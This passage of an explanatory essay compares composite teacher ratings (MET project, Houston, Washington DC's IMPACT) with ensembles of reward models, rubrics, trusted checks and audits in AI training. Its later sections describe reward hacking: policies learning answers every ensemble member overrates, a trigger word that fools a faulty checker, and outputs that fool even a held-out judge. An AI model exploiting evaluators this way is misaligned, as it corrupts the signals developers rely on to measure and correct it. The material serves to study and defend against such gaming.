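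| Weights (tests / observations / surveys) | Reliability | Correlation with gains on state tests | Correlation with gains on harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 / 2 / 17, chosen to predict state test gains | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The harder tests asked students to write and explain their answers. Compared with the weights in the first row, equal weights made the ratings much more stable and slightly better at predicting gains on those tests, but worse at predicting gains on state tests. The weights in the last row did no better than equal weights on any of the three measures. In elementary school mathematics, the weights chosen to predict state tests also predicted the harder tests best, at 0.31 compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

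The MET project suggested giving state tests between a third and a half of the weight. Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, objected that the data did not support roughly equal weights, because each measure captured a distinct component of teaching. The best predictor of a teacher's value-added score next year was this year's value-added score, and the same was true of observation ratings. Ratings designed to predict value-added scores correlated at only about 0.4 with ratings designed to predict observation ratings.

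The project's own technical paper, *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), supports much of this objection. It found a component common to all the measures, but also substantial lasting differences between them, and concluded that the best weights depend strongly on the target. Averaging therefore reduces chance error, but it also replaces "raises state test scores" with a broader definition of good teaching. A district can take more stable ratings as evidence of less chance error, but not as evidence that the broader definition is the right one.

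A measure's stated weight can differ from its actual influence on the combined rating. If observations and value-added each count for half, but observers give nearly everyone the same rating, the value-added scores mostly determine the ranking. With a standard deviation of 1 for value-added and 0.2 for observations, and no correlation between them, value-added accounts for 96 percent of the variance in the combined rating. AI developers have the same problem when they add up rewards on different scales.

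Observation scores also need averaging. The MET project found that adding a second observer raised reliability much more than having the same observer score a second lesson. This fits the formula above, since two ratings by one person share that person's severity and tastes. School administrators rated their own teachers somewhat higher than outsiders did, but ranked them similarly. The project suggested having outside observers visit a sample of teachers as a continuing check on bias within schools.

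### Houston's alignment dispute

A second measure stops being a check if people adjust it to match the first. The Houston teachers who won the right to pursue their due process claim also alleged that the district required supervisors to align ratings of classroom practice with value-added scores. In 2014–15, classroom practice counted for 50 percent of a teacher's appraisal and student performance for 30 percent. If supervisors had aligned the ratings completely, value-added scores would have determined 80 percent of the appraisal for a teacher whose student performance rating came from them.

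The district denied having such a policy. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found a genuine dispute of fact on this point, but rejected the equal protection claim because it did not see how aligning ratings amounted to classifying teachers. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the policy existed.

Supervisors can also shift their judgments towards the scores without being told to. The Shanker Institute's *Value-Added Versus Observations, Part Two* describes a randomized experiment in New York City in which seeing value-added scores changed principals' opinions of their teachers. A principal who takes the scores into account may form a better opinion, but if the district then averages that opinion with the same scores, it counts them twice.

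Suppose a value-added score and an observer's rating each equal the true quality of teaching plus an independent error, and that quality and both errors each have a variance of 1. The two measures then have a correlation of 0.50, and the error in their average has a variance of 0.50. If each observer moves the rating halfway towards the value-added score before submitting it, the correlation rises to 0.87, which looks like strong confirmation. But the average becomes less accurate, with an error variance of 0.625, because it counts part of the value-added error twice.

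A developer makes the same mistake by showing a judge the reward model's score before asking for a verdict, or by training one judge on another's labels and then treating their agreement as evidence.

### When combined ratings carried consequences

In 2009, Washington DC's public schools introduced IMPACT, a combined rating that particularly emphasized structured classroom observations. Teachers rated "minimally effective" two years in a row lost their jobs, while those rated "highly effective" two years in a row received a large permanent raise. Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers just below a cut-off with those just above it. These teachers are nearly identical except for the consequences they face, so a sudden difference in what they do next is probably due to those consequences.

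The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures among low-rated teachers by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teacher ratings, and high-rated teachers close to earning a large raise improved by 0.24. However, these gains were in the IMPACT rating itself, so they could partly reflect teachers learning what observers liked to see. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, found that the 2013 working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check for missing teachers and for initial differences between the groups.

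Student test scores provide a further check on the ratings. Melinda Adnot and colleagues estimated in 2017 that when low-rated teachers left Washington's schools, achievement in the affected grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. This is good evidence that the low-rated teachers' replacements did better, though some of the ratings were partly based on value-added scores.

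The Gates Foundation tried a similar approach in three school districts (Hillsborough County in Florida, Memphis and Pittsburgh) and four charter school networks. RAND's final evaluation, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher and colleagues, 2018), put the cost at about $575 million. The sites adopted combined ratings and used them to varying degrees in decisions about pay, training and dismissal. RAND compared their students with students in similar schools in the same states, and found no dramatic improvement in achievement or graduation. Its possible explanations included incomplete implementation, too little time, a flawed underlying theory, and similar reforms in the comparison schools. If both groups of schools had the reforms, comparing them can't measure the effect of having the reforms.

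*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of this difficulty by using the fact that states introduced their reforms in different years. It compared changes in states that had already introduced new evaluation systems with changes in states that had not. The data covered 44 states and Washington DC, according to the Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire*. The average effect was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in achievement and 1 percentage point in high school graduation and college enrolment.

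These findings conflict less than they appear to. Dee and Wyckoff estimated the effect of a threat on teachers near a cut-off, while Bleiberg and colleagues estimated the effect of a whole system on the average student in a state. Suppose the 0.27 improvement was entirely real, and teachers' effects on students have the spread of 0.15 used in the invented district. A threatened teacher's students would then gain about 0.04 student standard deviations. If one teacher in 20 faced the threat, the average student would gain 0.002, which is too small for the national study to detect. The departure of weak teachers would add a little more.

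Washington may also have been unusual. It carried out its threats and paid for its rewards, whereas NCTQ found that many state systems let teachers earn good ratings without meeting growth standards. Bleiberg and colleagues suggest five obstacles to national reform: political opposition, the decentralization of American schooling, limited capacity, the difficulty of transferring results from one place to another, and a failure to raise pay to compensate teachers for less secure and less satisfying jobs. According to Education Week, they also noted that the state systems fell short of recognized best practice for managing performance.

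The researchers found little evidence that effects varied with a system's rigor or features, which counts against the idea that better design would have solved the problem. However, principals may not have used the systems as designed. The Hechinger Report described an earlier version of the study as finding gains in about six states and losses in about six others. Some of that variation would occur by chance, so copying the six best states on that evidence alone would be risky. Even a successful system may not last. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, a later study of IMPACT, names leadership turnover and internal pressure to limit the toughest consequences as reasons its effects might fade.

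### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers can combine several reward models into an ensemble and choose how to handle disagreement among them. Mihaly and colleagues describe two rules for combining measures of teachers that apply equally well to reward models. A compensatory rule adds up the scores, so a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. A conjunctive rule requires an acceptable score on every measure.

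The difference matters because chance errors and exploitable errors call for different rules. Suppose each of five checkers wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones, all independently:

| Rule | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.93 |
| All five must accept | 0.03% | 41% | 0.59 |

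A majority vote of the five checkers gives the clearest signal, as measured by $J$, which determines how fast a policy learns when the checkers' errors are random. Requiring all five to accept an answer rejects many good answers but makes it much harder for a policy to find a trick that works. Neither rule stops a trick that all five checkers accept.

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tried conservative rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the same kind of setup as Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model standing in for true quality. One rule gave each answer the lowest reward from any member of the ensemble. Another subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

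$$r(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, the variance is taken over the members' rewards $r_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For best-of-$n$ sampling, these rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved true quality by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

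*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, than when only the last stage of training differed. Even with separate pretraining, policies learned to give answers that every member overrated. Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar answer only if the models judge it differently, so it misses any preference they all learned from the same data.

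More recent evidence on panels of judges suggests the same limit. Kohli tested whether other ways of counting votes, including weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, could recover the lost accuracy. The best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that a 2025 method that models what judges have in common did better. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two short texts known to fool judges. The survey found that researchers had not tested either approach in reinforcement learning, where training would favor answers that fool the whole panel.

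### Splitting one judgment into parts

Rubrics also give several scores for one answer. A judge who checks ten specific criteria is less free to score on a vague overall impression, and a developer can see which criteria an answer met. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written with the help of reference answers scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. In another study, incomplete rubrics lowered results gradually, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

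When one judge marks ten criteria, the marks aren't independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten marks give only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Hillsborough County's classroom observers similarly had ten competencies to rate, and adding a second observer still helped. The choice of judge also matters a great deal on difficult criteria. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items ranged from 56 to 85 percent, with met and unmet criteria counted equally.

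### Occasional trusted checks

A developer may have a checker that is nearly always right but too expensive to use on every answer. Egashira and colleagues tested how often such a checker is needed, using the arithmetic problems in which they had planted errors. They trained with a faulty checker on most steps and a perfect one on the rest.

When the planted error had previously made training stall, one trusted step in ten was enough to keep the policy improving, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. When the error had made training collapse, as with the programming word that earned full marks for any answer, one trusted step in ten only delayed the collapse slightly. Preventing the collapse took one trusted step in every two.

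The calculation for a trigger that works only half the time helps explain the difference. With one trusted step in ten, the programming word still earns a reward on 90 percent of steps, so honest answers earn more reward on average only once the policy's accuracy is above 90 percent. Its accuracy started at about 20 percent. With one trusted step in two, the threshold drops to 50 percent. These thresholds are approximate because the calculation ignores how GRPO-style methods rescale rewards within each group.

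Even where the trusted checks worked, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then gave every answer full marks, so the policy learned almost entirely from the training steps scored by the trusted checks. If a developer later removed those checks, the policy would still have the habit that fooled the faulty checker.

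Trusted labels help more when the developer chooses where to use them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied majority-vote training, which treats a policy's most common answer as correct. They supplied true answers to 20 percent of the problems, but training still collapsed when they chose those problems at random or chose the ones on which the policy seemed least certain.

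Their measure of where a true answer is most valuable compares the advantages $A$ that the policy's answers would get with the true label and the advantages $\tilde A$ they get from the majority vote:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i}(A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}$$

A true label is most useful on a problem that the policy usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right. In a group of eight answers, if the majority is right, the true label changes nothing and $s$ is 0. If five answers agree on a wrong number and the other three are also wrong, the true label removes a false signal, and $s$ is 2.8. If two of those three are correct instead, the true label also rewards those two, and $s$ is 5.3.

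Nobody can calculate $s$ before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues trained small models to predict it. Their method kept majority votes that seemed reliable, bought labels where $s$ was likely to be large, and dropped the remaining problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was:

| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
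| 20% chosen by the new method | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All problems | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Part of the improvement came from dropping unreliable problems. The simpler selection methods also improved when the researchers trained only on the problems with true labels and ignored the majority votes. But choosing randomly among the doubtful problems instead of using the predicted $s$ made the method worse, so the targeting also helped.

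Targeted labels concentrate on an evaluator's likely mistakes, so they are a poor way to estimate how often it is wrong. A developer who wants to correct the training and also know the error rate needs a separate random sample.

### A low score as a reason to look closer

Districts can use value-added scores in the same selective way. The Shanker Institute notes that even strong opponents of value-added in evaluations often accept it as a "trigger" for help such as training. A mistake does less harm there than in a dismissal, so the scores don't have to be as accurate.

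Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers, 100 of whom teach badly, and low scores flag 60 of the weak teachers and 90 of the others. If the district dismissed everyone flagged, 60 percent of the dismissals would be mistakes. Suppose instead that trained observers who haven't seen the scores first visit the 150 flagged teachers, and confirm a problem for 80 percent of the weak ones and 10 percent of the others. The district would then dismiss 48 weak teachers and nine others, so 16 percent of the dismissals would be mistakes. If the observers knew the scores and therefore confirmed a problem for half of the others, 45 of the 93 dismissals would be mistakes. The observations are useful mainly because they are independent of the scores, but they can't find the 40 weak teachers whom the scores missed.

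AI developers already do something similar with rule-based checkers, which tend to reject correct answers in unusual formats. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that such a checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and lengthened each training step by 6 percent. Because this second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, it cannot catch wrong answers that the rule already accepts. The study also did not report how many additional wrong answers TinyV accepted. When the concern is gaming, high-scoring answers most need a second check.

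Weak evidence can also be more useful as one factor in a decision than as a pass-or-fail test. Researchers in another study in the survey used a tool to check answers before majority-vote training. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it approved were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still produced better results than ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse. A district applies the same principle when it counts a low value-added score as one piece of evidence instead of an automatic ground for dismissal.

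### Audits with nothing at stake

Trusted checks and second looks change what happens to the teacher or the policy, so each gives whichever is being scored a new reason to adapt. An audit test avoids this because its results have no consequences. This is how the federal NAEP test could reveal inflated state scores, but because only a sample of students takes it, it can't identify which teachers inflated them.

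For a policy, the equivalent is an evaluator that the developer never uses, either as a reward or to choose among training runs or model versions. Picking the version with the highest score from this evaluator brings back the winner's curse, and after many such choices the evaluator becomes part of the optimization.

An audit kept out of training can still fail if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained policies against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, then used a separate "gold" judge to measure true quality. The policies learned answers that fooled the gold judge too, reaching a win rate of 89.6 percent on a set of creative-writing tasks. In a different experiment, an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six training runs in which a policy had exploited the judge.

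The safest audits depend on a different kind of evidence. In one surveyed study, the majority's answer to a mathematics problem could earn a reward only after passing a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. For one model, policies trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for policies trained with the true answers. Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong statement if the problem is translated badly, but being long, polite or popular doesn't help an answer pass. Most open-ended tasks have no such proof, so their audits need people who check facts and sources without seeing the judge's score.
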